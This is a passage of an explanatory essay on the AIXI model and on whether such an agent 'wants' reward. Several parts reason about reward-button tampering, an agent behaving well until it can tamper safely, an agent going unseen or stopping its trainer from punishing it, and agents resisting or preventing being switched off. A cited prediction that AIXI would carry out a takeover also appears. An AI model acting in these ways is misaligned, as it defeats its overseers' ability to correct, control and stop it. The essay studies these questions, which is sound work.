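Here ε is a small positive number. The new mix ξ′ is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some weight in it.

If ε = 0.01, the weights of ν and ξ are in a ratio of 100 to 1, so AIXI gives ν a probability of about 99%. A policy's value runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means full reward at every future step. If AIXI departs from π, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so departing is worth less than 0.01. If it follows π, it gets whatever π would earn under the ordinary mix. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01, even if another policy would actually earn 0.99.

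Experience doesn't change this. Both environments predict the same percepts as long as AIXI follows π, so nothing it sees can shift weight from one to the other. AIXI deviates from π only when π is doing so badly that AIXI has almost no reward to lose.

If π is the policy of working and never touching the button, this AIXI never touches it. But π could also be the policy of pressing the button at every step, and then AIXI would continue as long as it expected even a little reward from pressing. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy, there is a universal prior under which it is the only optimal policy for an agent with a finite lifetime. Their result therefore counts against any flat prediction about whether AIXI would tamper with its reward.

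Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", which gives AIXI no reason to prefer one action to another. With two possible actions per step and a lifetime of *m* steps, the universal computer uses the first *m* bits of each program as a key to scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all the keys, every sequence of actions has the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. They call this computer unnatural, since even its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. The result also fails if the lifetime increases while the computer stays the same.

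Nobody would pick either of these priors by accident, so they are weak evidence of what a typical AIXI would do. But Leike and Hutter found no agreed way to choose a natural universal computer that would settle the question.

### Whether the caution is a fault

One defence of AIXI is that its caution is reasonable. The choice of universal computer encodes some knowledge about the world, because it determines which ideas are simple to express. An agent that starts out almost certain that stepping left means permanent ruin is right not to step left to check. On this view, the starting belief is at fault, and no general agent could do better with it.

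The reply adds that people can correct the belief by supplying experience. AIXI's formula treats past actions as fixed inputs, regardless of who chose them, so trainers could give AIXI a record of interactions in which someone else chose the actions. If the record contains one departure from the dogmatic policy followed by any reward above zero, it permanently refutes ν, and AIXI goes back to planning with the ordinary mix.

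This works well against the dogmatic prior as Leike and Hutter define it, though a modified prior could predict ruin only for departures that come after the record ends. It also doesn't keep AIXI away from its reward button. If the record includes one press followed by a reward of 1, the probability of the button program rises from 1/1025 to 1, and AIXI will press from then on at any horizon, even a single step. Trainers could leave such presses out of the record, but AIXI would then hold back only because it hadn't learned what the button does, and one accidental press would be enough to teach it.

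Leike and Hutter mention other remedies, such as adding a separate exploration component to AIXI or making it optimistic about environments it hasn't tested. An agent that explores more is less likely to get stuck with a bad policy, and it is also more likely to find out what its reward button does.

### Death as the end of percepts

The worst outcome considered so far is a world that keeps running but gives no reward, though AIXI's mathematics also allows for a world that stops. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture print percepts for a while and then stop, so the probabilities AIXI gives to all possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.95, the missing 0.05 is the probability AIXI gives to programs that have stopped printing.

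Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. Without a new percept, AIXI cannot act again, because its policy needs a percept to respond to. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and where the reward is always 0. No programmer has to choose that value, because a reward that never arrives adds nothing to the sum.

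Their version of AIXI counts the rewards that come before death. Hutter's original formula omits from its sum any program that stops before the last cycle, so the rewards that program gave earlier don't count either.

Because the value of death is fixed at zero, the range of rewards affects the agent's choices. Subtracting 1 from every reward would normally leave those choices unchanged, but here it lowers the value of every outcome except death. Moving rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

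Consider an agent with 100 steps left that earns 0.6 per step by working. It can also tamper with its reward, which has a 50% chance of killing it at once and otherwise brings the maximum reward for all 100 steps.

| Range of rewards | Expected total from working | Expected total from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | 0.5 × 100 × 1 = 50 |
| −1 to 0 | 100 × (−0.4) = −40 | 0 |

The odds and the difference between 0.6 and the maximum are the same in both rows, yet the agent refuses the gamble in the first and accepts it in the second. With the negative range, an action certain to kill it would also score 0. Hutter's prediction that AIXI would resist tampering to avoid death therefore depends on a choice of scale that might seem a mere convention.

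Martin and colleagues prove the general point for an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that means certain death. It takes such an action whenever one is available if all rewards are negative. They suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, since an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could endanger people. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end itself is a significant design problem.

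An AIXI that has to learn about its environment also can't learn from its own death. Suppose it starts with equal confidence in two worlds that are identical except that one carries a 10% risk of death at every step and the other carries none. Each time it survives, the odds it gives the risky world are multiplied by 0.9. After 50 steps they are about 1 to 194, even if the risky world is the real one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the course of action it actually takes, whatever the true risk.

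An AIXI that tampers in dangerous ways and happens to survive will therefore grow bolder. But surviving can't make it bolder about actions it never takes. In an example from Martin and colleagues, an AIXI that never jumps off a cliff sees the same percepts whether or not jumping is fatal, so it has no reason to drop its belief that a jump may kill it. The same is true of a button that AIXI has always been afraid to press.

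It is less clear how seriously to take any of this as a theory of death. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* calls using such incomplete probabilities "primarily a technical trick" and says it makes no difference whether the missing part means that the agent dies or that the environment ends. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions death as one interpretation and develops a wider class of utility functions for AIXI. If an agent's utility function assigned some value to a history that had ended, death would no longer have to count as zero.

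### Training AIXI to protect itself

Hutter thought that a robot with an AIXI brain would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. In a forum post, *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?*, Stuart Armstrong considers how much such a teacher could achieve. He responds to the objection that AIXI can't represent itself as part of the world, and would therefore destroy itself in pursuit of reward. Armstrong accepts that AIXI can't learn about itself, but argues that it could learn to behave as if it had.

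Suppose a switch turns AIXI off for an hour. AIXI can model this as the universe jumping forward an hour whenever someone presses the switch, so it doesn't need to know that it has been off. It loses an hour in which it could have influenced things, so it will probably try to stop people from pressing the switch.

Armstrong then imagines a trainer who controls the reward channel and lowers AIXI's reward whenever something dangerous comes near it, so that AIXI gets better at keeping danger away. If a robot repairs AIXI, the trainer can reward AIXI for leaving the robot intact or building copies of it. If the threats are varied enough, AIXI might end up with plans that look very much like self-defence, although it has no model of itself. Armstrong doesn't claim this would necessarily work, and says it might take a trainer of "unfeasibly large intelligence". Armstrong concludes that categorical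 statements about how AIXI would or wouldn't behave are wrong.

One commenter objected that AIXI might learn a different rule from the one the trainer intended. The reward falls when the trainer notices a danger, so "human sensing danger is bad" would predict the reward better than the danger itself would. AIXI might then remove the trainer's fear and leave the danger in place. Another commenter pointed out that training AIXI this way only replaces its prior with the one it has after seeing the training data. They thought it generally better to choose a prior and build it in directly.

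The first objection applies equally to a trainer who tries to keep AIXI away from the reward channel by lowering its reward whenever it goes near. Two hypotheses fit these lessons. One is that going near the channel itself lowers the reward. The other is that the trainer lowers the reward after seeing AIXI there, in which case AIXI could get as much reward as it liked by going unseen or by stopping the trainer from reacting. AIXI can't learn which is true from more lessons of the same kind, because the trainer can punish only the approaches they see.

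## The view that AIXI wants nothing

People who disagree about whether AIXI would seize its reward button usually agree that it pursues reward. The 2022 commenter who denied that AIXI wants or needs anything rejected even that. Part of the denial came from confusing AIXI with Solomonoff induction, but someone can read the formula correctly, including its reward terms, and still hold that a calculation of this kind has no wants.

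Several separate arguments lead to this view, and they differ a good deal in strength. One of them, applied consistently, gives AIXI a goal.

### A machine that only follows instructions

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025) makes the simplest argument in his blog post *Computers Don't Want*. He was replying to a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who reason about advanced AI as though it had desires. Fortnow thinks of all computing as a Turing machine, which in his view has no wants because it only follows simple instructions.

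Fortnow grants that simple instructions can produce behaviour nobody can foresee. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can tell from any program's code whether its output has some interesting property. But he warns against treating our failure to understand a program as evidence that it has desires. If an AI system seems to pursue a goal, he attributes this to its training, and he thinks calling the system an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

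The warning is a good one, since people do start to talk about wants when they lose track of a mechanism. But it doesn't explain why they attribute a goal to AIXI, which has had no training and whose mechanism fits on one line. People say that AIXI pursues reward because they have read the formula and seen that the chosen action maximises a sum of rewards.

That leaves the claim that whatever merely follows instructions cannot want anything. Strictly speaking, this covers the computable AIXItl and not AIXI itself.

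Readers of the post soon asked whether the argument also applies to people. One asked why Fortnow believed that humans have a special independent agency, and suggested that following instructions at a low level might be agency at a higher level of description. Another said that if brains do something fundamentally different from computation, someone should say what the mechanism is, and that otherwise computation can give rise to agents that at least strongly appear to have desires.

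A single neuron responds to chemical and electrical signals and wants nothing. If no system built from such parts can want anything, people can't either. A defender of the argument could accept that people want nothing, but would then have found no difference between people and AIXI. The defender could instead argue that wanting requires something brains have and computers lack, such as consciousness or a living body. That might work, but the argument would then depend on that difference. The remark about instructions would add nothing to it, because a program can do things that no single instruction in it does, such as play chess.

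In a similar exchange in 2022, one commenter argued that being hard-coded cannot matter, because the universe is deterministic and so a human is as fixed as a chess program. The other replied that determinism is not an established fact. This is fair, but it doesn't show that being hard-coded prevents a program from wanting things. If a programmer made AIXI break ties with random numbers, its actions would be harder to predict, but nobody would think it had started to want something as a result.

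The sceptics have a stronger argument about the burden of proof. Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems are agents that can act, without addressing whether or how this is possible. The same complaint applies to Hutter's model. Hutter calls whatever outputs the actions an "agent", so the label is no evidence that AIXI really is one.

We also have reason to distrust our intuitions about AIXI, because evolved animals have drives and we easily assume that drives come with intelligence. Drexler (2025) points out in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that every intelligence we have known came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped how we think about intelligence in general. Solomonoff induction supports this caution because it predicts well without pursuing anything, but AIXI also maximises reward.

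### Exchanging one goal for another

The commenter who denied that AIXI wants anything also proposed that talk of goals, aims and drives is meaningful only if someone could replace them with others, even if that took retraining. On this view, being good at something doesn't show that a system is optimising for it, but if you can change what the system is good at without changing the rest of it, you can infer that it was optimising for something.

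The test is meant to exclude toasters. A toaster makes toast, but no part of it represents toast as a goal, so it has no goal to replace. To make ice instead, you would have to build a different machine.

The commenter thought that nearly all chess software would fail as well, since a hard-coded chess program couldn't do something else just because it wanted to. The other participant answered with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A program of this type searches through possible moves and replies, scores each resulting position, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force, so reversing the sign of the score makes it play to lose.

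Suppose the score is the number of pieces the program has minus the number its opponent has. Move A leads to +1 or +4, depending on the reply, and move B leads to −6 or −2. The program scores each move by its worst outcome, so A gets +1, B gets −6, and it plays A. With the sign changed, A leads to −1 or −4 and B leads to +6 or +2. The worst outcomes are now −4 for A and +2 for B, so it plays B. The search, the rules of chess and the program's forecasts of what each move leads to stay the same. The commenter who raised the example thought that a single minus sign would make Deep Blue a passable player of losing chess, and that some changes to its library of openings would make it a better one.

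AIXI passes the test even more clearly. Ring and Orseau write its planning rule in a form that keeps the goal apart from everything else:

$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

Here *h* is the history of actions and percepts, |*h*| is its length, and *v* is the value that the agent at time *t* places on reaching that history. The function *u* scores the history, *w* sets how much each step counts, and ρ gives the probability of each percept *o* after action *a*. A percept includes the reward. AIXI is the case in which ρ is the universal prior and *u* is the latest reward. Replacing *u* gives an agent with the same beliefs and a different aim. Ring and Orseau produced their agents that seek goals, predictions or knowledge by replacing *u* and making some changes to *w*.

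The earlier example of two programs and a button shows what the exchange does. Looking one step ahead, AIXI expected a reward of 0.6 from working and 0.2 from pressing the button, so it worked. Now let *u* be 1 minus the reward, so that the agent prefers low rewards. The altered agent makes the same predictions about the button as AIXI did, but working now scores 0.4 and pressing scores 0.8, so it presses.

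By the commenter's own test, AIXI has a goal, though the commenter concluded that it doesn't. The commenter was right that not every AI system has a replaceable goal module, but AIXI does. AIXI even meets the test more clearly than a human being does, since nobody knows how to replace a person's desire for food with another desire and leave the rest of the person unchanged.

A trainer can also change what AIXI does without changing *u*, by rewarding it for losing at chess instead of winning. Different actions then bring reward, but AIXI's formula still maximises the same sum.

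The other participant objected that anything can be changed into anything else, with enough changes. Adding one minus sign would make Deep Blue play to lose. A neural network that plays chess might need new values for almost all of its internal parameters, though a small change to its training would have produced a network that plays to lose. Even earlier, a small change in the project's specification could have led the programmers to write different code. There is no sharp boundary between these cases, so the test needs some limit on how large a change may be and when in a system's history it may happen.

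This objection makes the test vague, but it doesn't affect AIXI, which is at the easy end of the range. It matters more for the toaster, because most toasters have a dial that sets how brown the toast gets. If turning the dial counts as exchanging one goal for another, then toasters have goals.

An account of wanting that excludes toasters needs a further condition, and the 2022 exchange supplies one, which is that the system can find new ways to reach its goal. A toaster can't devise new ways of making toast, whereas Deep Blue could find moves that no human had thought of. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a forum post, likewise treats adaptation as the most important mark of goal-directed agents, which do things for reasons. It suggests a complementary test, in which the world changes, the goal stays the same, and we see whether the system adapts. A typical toaster will heat an empty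 slot just as it heats bread. If someone disconnected AIXI's button after it had begun to give reward, AIXI would put more weight on programs that predict zero reward from the button, and it would go back to work.

AIXI therefore has an exchangeable goal and adapts its means to that goal. A sceptic can still say that having a goal in this sense is not enough for wanting. The commenter claimed only that goals require exchangeability, not that exchangeability is enough for a desire.

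### Whether AIXI learns

The same commenter said that AIXI is not a learning system. This is true in the sense that experience never changes AIXI's formula. In principle, one could list every possible history with the action the formula assigns to it before AIXI received its first percept. Running AIXI would then amount to looking up actions in that list.

But the same is true of any learning program that makes no random choices. Its code stays fixed, and one could list its response to every possible history. What it has learned is kept in a record that changes, and in AIXI that record is the history itself, together with the weights that follow from it. In the button example, a single press that brings reward is enough to change AIXI's predictions and later actions, so a fixed formula can have changing beliefs.

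For comparison, Ring and Orseau define an agent that really doesn't learn. They replace ρ in the planning rule with a function μ that assigns probability 1 to the true environment. This agent knows from the start what every action will lead to, so it can learn nothing from its percepts. The table compares it with two versions of AIXI in the button example, each with a horizon that moves along with the agent.

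| Which program is true | Agent told the truth | AIXI looking 20 steps ahead | AIXI looking 5 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button pays nothing | Always works | Presses once, then always works | Always works |
| Button pays 1 | Always presses | Always presses | Always works |

The agent makes the single wasted press in the third column to find out what happens. An agent that couldn't learn would have no reason to make that press, and it wouldn't change its behaviour after seeing the result.

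Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to eventually act like its fully informed counterpart. The last column shows why this is too optimistic as a general rule. AIXI is a learning agent, but with a short horizon it can fail to learn what matters.

The commenter's remark makes more sense as a point about *u*, because percepts change what AIXI predicts but never change *u*. In animals and in many artificial learners, reward seems to change aims as well as predictions. A forum post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, compares one family of learning algorithms to an agent with desires plus "a little demon that manipulates the desires of that agent". AIXI has no such demon, so it predicts rewards and adds them up, but they never give it a new aim.

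### Desire as a form of learning

Whether this matters depends on what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory among philosophers is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this theory, AIXI desires reward almost by definition if its weights count as beliefs. Someone who thinks that AIXI wants nothing therefore needs a theory in which desire requires more than this disposition.

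On one account, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so. The philosopher Galen Strawson defends this account and holds that desire requires consciousness. Nothing in AIXI's formula describes a feeling. But evidence suggests that people can want things they don't enjoy. *Can machines have desires?*, a student thesis by Tan, cites a 1991 experiment in which heroin users in hospital had to press a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get a dose of morphine. They did it for doses as low as 3.75 milligrams, which gave them no pleasure and which they rated as worthless, but not for salt water. This is evidence against tying desire to pleasure, but it can't show that desire is possible without consciousness, since the patients were conscious.

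Timothy Schroeder, a philosopher who draws heavily on neuroscience, argues that the brain's dopamine system is the common cause of the things we associate with desire, including action, pleasure and some kinds of attention. The system's output drives an unconscious form of learning in which reward strengthens the dispositions that led to it. Schroeder concludes that desire consists in this learning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. On this view, desires typically affect action and feeling, but they don't have to.

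If desire requires a special signal that reinforces behaviour, AIXI has no desires, even though it does everything for the sake of reward. A high reward strengthens AIXI's tendency to repeat what it just did only by changing its predictions, and a low reward is equally good evidence for changing them.

Schroeder's theory might require such a mechanism, or it might require only the mechanism's effects. Tan describes the relevant learning as strengthening dispositions in ways that make a system better able to get the reward again, and allows that things other than neurons could carry the signal. After a press is rewarded, AIXI is certainly more disposed to press again. But Tan applies the theory to actor-critic systems, in which one component chooses actions and another evaluates them and sends back a learning signal, and concludes that these systems can plausibly have desires. They are a more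 favourable case than AIXI, which has no component that evaluates its past actions and adjusts another component.

AIXI comes closer to having desires under a later revision of the theory. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) identifies a desire with the reward system's prediction that something will be rewarding, whereas the original theory was based on how the system treats the thing on receiving it. AIXI makes such predictions about every option it considers, but Solomonoff induction also predicts rewards if someone gives it a record of them. To attribute desires to AIXI but not to Solomonoff induction, Pober's theory would have to require that a system also use the prediction to choose what to do.

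The theory is also controversial as an account of human desire. A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the book conflates two meanings of "reward". In experimental psychology, a reward is whatever reinforces behaviour, while in ordinary speech it is something a person has earned or worked for. On Schroeder's account, a hungry child who reaches for a roll wants it only as a means to keeping the body in balance, which the review also finds hard to accept. Hutter uses "reward" in a third sense, for a number that an agent adds up, and the word alone doesn't show whether the agent desires anything.

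The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty for Schroeder's theory, which implies that a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them or being moved to do anything about them. AIXI may be the reverse case, a system that does everything it can to get reward but, on this theory, doesn't desire it. If the theory has both results, it differs somewhat from what people ordinarily mean by wanting, so it is a weak basis for insisting that AIXI wants nothing.

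### Borrowed meaning

John Searle, a philosopher of mind, gave a different reason for denying that computers want anything. He distinguished original intentionality from derived intentionality, where intentionality is the property of being about something. A person's thought about rain is about rain without anyone's help, whereas the word "rain" is about rain only because people use it that way. Searle held that a computer's symbols, like the word, have only derived intentionality. In his best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules that let him answer Chinese messages fluently without understanding any of his answers.

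On this view, the number called *r* in AIXI's formula stands for reward only because people interpret it that way. People also interpret one of the programs as describing a world with a button in it. Without those interpretations, nothing in the calculation is about rewards or buttons. Since a desire has to be for something, the view concludes that AIXI has no desires.

One reply is that AIXI's symbols are more closely connected to the world than words on a page are, because percepts from the environment rule out some programs and the remaining ones track what the button actually does. Many philosophers think that such a connection, established by learning or evolution, is what gives symbols meaning in the first place. It is also hard to see why a goal would not be AIXI's own just because a designer put it there, since people really want to eat even though evolution gave them their hunger.

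Searle would not have accepted either reply. He thought that brains produce original intentionality through their biological powers, as stomachs produce digestion, and that running the right program is not enough. His view states a difference between brains and computers, which Fortnow's argument did not, but it relies on powers of the brain that Searle left for biologists to identify. It also concerns physical things, and AIXI is a definition with no physical powers, so Searle's question can arise only for a machine built to approximate AIXI.

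On Searle's view, a machine like AIXI might behave exactly as if it wanted reward. He never denied that a computer could produce the same outputs as a mind, which is why the man in his Chinese room answers perfectly.

### Agency that comes from learning

The philosopher Patrick Butlin sets a requirement that AIXI is much more likely to meet. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he asks what separates agents from systems that merely do a job, as a heart does. He compares two neural networks. AlexNet learned to label photographs from a training process that supplied the correct label after each attempt, and its answers didn't affect which picture came next. DQN learned to play Atari video games. It received only the change in score, and each move affected what it saw next, so it had to learn moves that earn no points immediately but make later points possible.

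Butlin proposes that a system is an agent only if it has come to produce its outputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to their instrumental value, meaning what they contribute to later success. AlexNet does not meet this condition. DQN does, and so does R-Max, an algorithm that learns tables of each action's results and rewards, looks a fixed number of steps ahead, and begins the most rewarding sequence it finds. A planner whose programmer has given it a complete model does not meet the condition, because it has learned nothing.

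R-Max is the closest of these to AIXI, which also builds its predictions from experience and then searches forward. A running system that worked like AIXI would therefore be an agent by this standard. Ring and Orseau's fully informed variant would not, although it plans in the same way and often performs better. The commenter was right that it matters a great deal whether AIXI learns, but wrong to think that it doesn't.

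Butlin also thinks that two systems can behave identically while only one of them is an agent. If engineers trained a network to copy DQN's moves from examples, the copy would not be an agent, because its training would not have depended on what the moves achieve. By the same reasoning, a machine that looked up AIXI's actions in a finished list would not be an agent either. But a learner that engineers freeze after training remains an agent, because its past learning still explains what it does.

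Butlin holds that systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of their outputs. AIXI has learned nothing in its first cycle, but it already compares every possible plan. If its prior happened to favour the right program, it might try to capture its reward immediately, even though, oddly, it would not yet be an agent on Butlin's account.

A system can also be an agent without wanting anything. Butlin says his account of goals does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. He goes further in a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), concluding that learners that plan by searching forward with a model of their environment can do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. A working AIXI would search forward in this way.

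Whether anything could feel good or bad to such a system is a separate question. Butlin notes in his slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that a simple network in training never "sees" its reward. The training process adjusts the network after it has responded, so the reward doesn't affect how it handled that input. AIXI receives its reward as an input and reasons from it. Butlin's conditions for a good or bad experience include a state that evaluates something and feeds into further thinking, and he discusses AlphaGo's estimates of future board positions as a possible example. AIXI's estimates of future histories play a similar part in its planning. But Butlin also requires that the state be conscious, and AIXI's definition doesn't settle whether any of its states are.

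### Harm without wants

Fortnow's argument leads him to worry less about AI developing a hostile agency of its own than about people misusing it or trusting it too much. Misuse and excessive trust are serious dangers, but denying that AI has wants doesn't remove the danger from what AI itself might do. None of the earlier calculations assumes that the agent wants anything, not even the one in which it behaves well until it can tamper more safely. Someone who denies that the agent wanted the reward should still expect the same actions in the same order.

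Machines that want nothing have killed people. The user who opened the 2022 forum discussion mentioned the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false sensor readings while the pilots tried to pull it up. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators could explain what the software did without asking whether it wanted anything.

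*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, holds that systems such as AlphaGo seem to lack "real caring", and that an AI indifferent to its goals seems more like a tool. AIXI may be indifferent in the sense that it has no feelings about its reward, but it doesn't rank all outcomes equally, and the ranking determines what it does. Its lack of feelings therefore wouldn't necessarily make it easy to stop.

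Another participant in the forum discussion gave the example of a chess program, which does nothing to stop people from switching it off because its search covers only what happens on the board. If a programmer added a state in which someone switches the program off and it loses the game, along with a move that prevents this, even a very simple search would choose that move whenever the alternative was being switched off.

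## The view that wanting is a pattern in what a system does

Someone playing against a strong chess program can predict its moves better by assuming it wants to win than by studying its circuits. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief and desire on observations like this. He holds that a system has a desire if we can reliably predict what it does by assuming it has that desire. We can apply this test without first settling whether the system is conscious or merely follows instructions, so the theory avoids most of the arguments that AIXI wants nothing.

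### Dennett's chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three "stances" for predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through the hardware. This would work in principle but take enormous labour, and people mostly keep this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, one follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part works as designed. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict this way.

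The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the opponent predicts that the computer will make the most rational move, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the computer has. These predictions can be wrong, because the computer's design may have a weakness or the opponent may misjudge which move is best. But they were the only practical way to predict the moves of the best programs of the time.

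In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He did not claim that the chess computer really has beliefs and desires, and he thought that calling them something else would change none of the predictions. The choice of stance is practical. Anyone may refuse the intentional stance altogether and, as he put it, "accept its checkmates". The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when reprogramming it and the physical stance when repairing it.

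Ten years later he went further. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The strategy has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to desire, on the same basis.
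4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Whether the strategy works is a matter of fact. If astrology reliably predicted some people's lives, those people would be "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows there are none. In Dennett's view, belief is therefore objective, although one can detect it only by trying the strategy and seeing how well it works. In a passage of the essay reproduced online as *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines a Martian who predicts human affairs from physics alone. The Martian would be amazed to see an ordinary person's forecast come true after so many complicated physical events. It misses a pattern that persists through disturbances which "might as well be considered random".

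The strategy also works on some very simple things. Dennett's thermostat turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. He also mentions an electrician who protected a pump by reasoning that lightning wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. But Dennett requires the strategy to produce many reliable predictions, and it produces very few about lightning. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sets a stricter condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. A description of its physiology would probably not show what these have in common, so we learn something new by saying that the animal has a goal. A thermostat does one thing in response to one kind of input, and its mechanism already fully explains that behavior.

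AIXI is more like the animal. Depending on its evidence, it may work, press its button, or behave well for 100 steps before tampering, and in each case it does what it expects to bring the most reward. People can't use the physical stance to predict AIXI, because AIXI is a definition and has no hardware. The design stance means evaluating the formula, which is feasible only in toy cases such as the one with two programs and a button. For an AIXI in a world like ours, people have to ask what a rational reward maximiser would do, as Cohen and colleagues did when they predicted that it would find and carry out a takeover.

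Such predictions also depend on ascribing the right beliefs. By default, Dennett credits a system with the relevant truths that its experience has made available, and he says that any false belief needs a special explanation. AIXI's universal prior can provide that explanation. Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, for example, AIXI expects ruin if it departs from one particular policy. An observer who doesn't know that AIXI has this prior will wrongly predict adventurous behaviour.

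### When the goal is the shorter description

A participant in the 2022 forum discussion *Why are we sure that AI will want something* proposed a test close to Dennett's idea. Suppose a computation takes an input *X* and produces an output *Y*, which affects a quantity *Z*. The computation is an optimiser if "*Y* is whatever makes *Z* as large as possible" explains its behaviour more simply than describing *Y* as a function of *X*.

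| System | Description by mechanism | Description by goal | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster with a timer chip | Heats for as long as the dial says | Does whatever brings the bread to the chosen brownness | Mechanism |
| Deep Blue | Its full program | Plays the moves that lead to a win | Goal |
| Solomonoff predictor | Gives each possible next bit its share of the remaining weight | Gives the forecast with the best expected accuracy, judged by those same weights | Mechanism |
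| AIXI | A list of every possible history with the action that follows | Takes the action with the highest expected reward | Goal |

The participant excluded toasters without chips because they compute nothing, and gave Deep Blue as an example of an optimiser. The short description of Deep Blue isn't exact, since the machine lost the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov, but the description predicts a lot for its length.

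The Solomonoff predictor is a less obvious case, but describing it as aiming at accuracy doesn't help explain what it does. If *Z* is the accuracy it actually achieves, the description gives the wrong forecast. In the earlier example of the sequence 01010, the most accurate forecast for a sequence that really does alternate would give the next 1 a probability of 100%, but the predictor gives it 97%. If *Z* is instead the accuracy the predictor expects, the description has to include the predictor's own weights. The forecast follows directly from those weights, so mentioning a goal only makes the description longer.

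The shortest known definition of AIXI already takes the form of a goal, but the test concerns the simplest explanation of behaviour, and some versions of AIXI behave very simply. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior might follow only the policy of always working. "It always works" is then a shorter description than anything about rewards and priors, so this AIXI fails the test even though its formula contains the same maximum as every other AIXI's. Judging a system by its formula can therefore give a different answer from judging it by its behaviour, and this view uses behaviour.

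The same participant offered a version that explicitly depends on the observer. A system is an optimiser relative to you if you know more about *Z* than about *Y*. For example, you may be almost certain that a chess program will beat you but have no idea which move it will play next. If you knew the program well enough to work out every move, you wouldn't need the concept of an optimiser.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this kind of comparison into a probability. An observer sees a system's inputs *x* and outputs *y* and considers two families of explanation. A device is a rule that maps the history so far to the next output. An agent has a goal and takes one of the best actions for that goal, except for some fraction of careless steps. Each family is a weighted mix of all its members, like the mix of programs in Solomonoff induction. If *M*_g is the probability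 that the mix of agents gives to the observed outputs, *M*_d is the probability from the mix of devices, and the observer starts with no preference between them, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and what was in front of it, while an agent headed for one of the balloons. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation.

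| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the scores differ by 6.85, so the odds in favour of an agent are *e*^6.85, or about 940 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. The clumsy route also counts as an agent's, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there. A rule about turning at walls predicts the wall-follower's moves far better than saying it "wants to avoid walls", as an onlooker might.

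Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version, in which the observer considers every computable reward function instead of four balloons and gives simpler functions more weight. They call this "inverting" AIXI because the observer starts from the actions and infers which rewards an ideal agent would have been pursuing.

In the ideal version, the devices include every computable rule, and so include programs that plan. An observer can therefore redescribe any agent as a device by adding an interpreter, a fixed piece of code that works out the best actions for a given goal. If the interpreter takes 10 bits, the evidence can never favour the agent by more than about 1,000 to 1, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well as length. But the agents' planning time is still not penalised, so now everything may look like an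 agent, and they suggest an extra penalty on complicated goals to compensate. Whether a planning program counts as an agent thus depends partly on how the observer penalises computing time and complexity.

### Whether any behaviour maximises something

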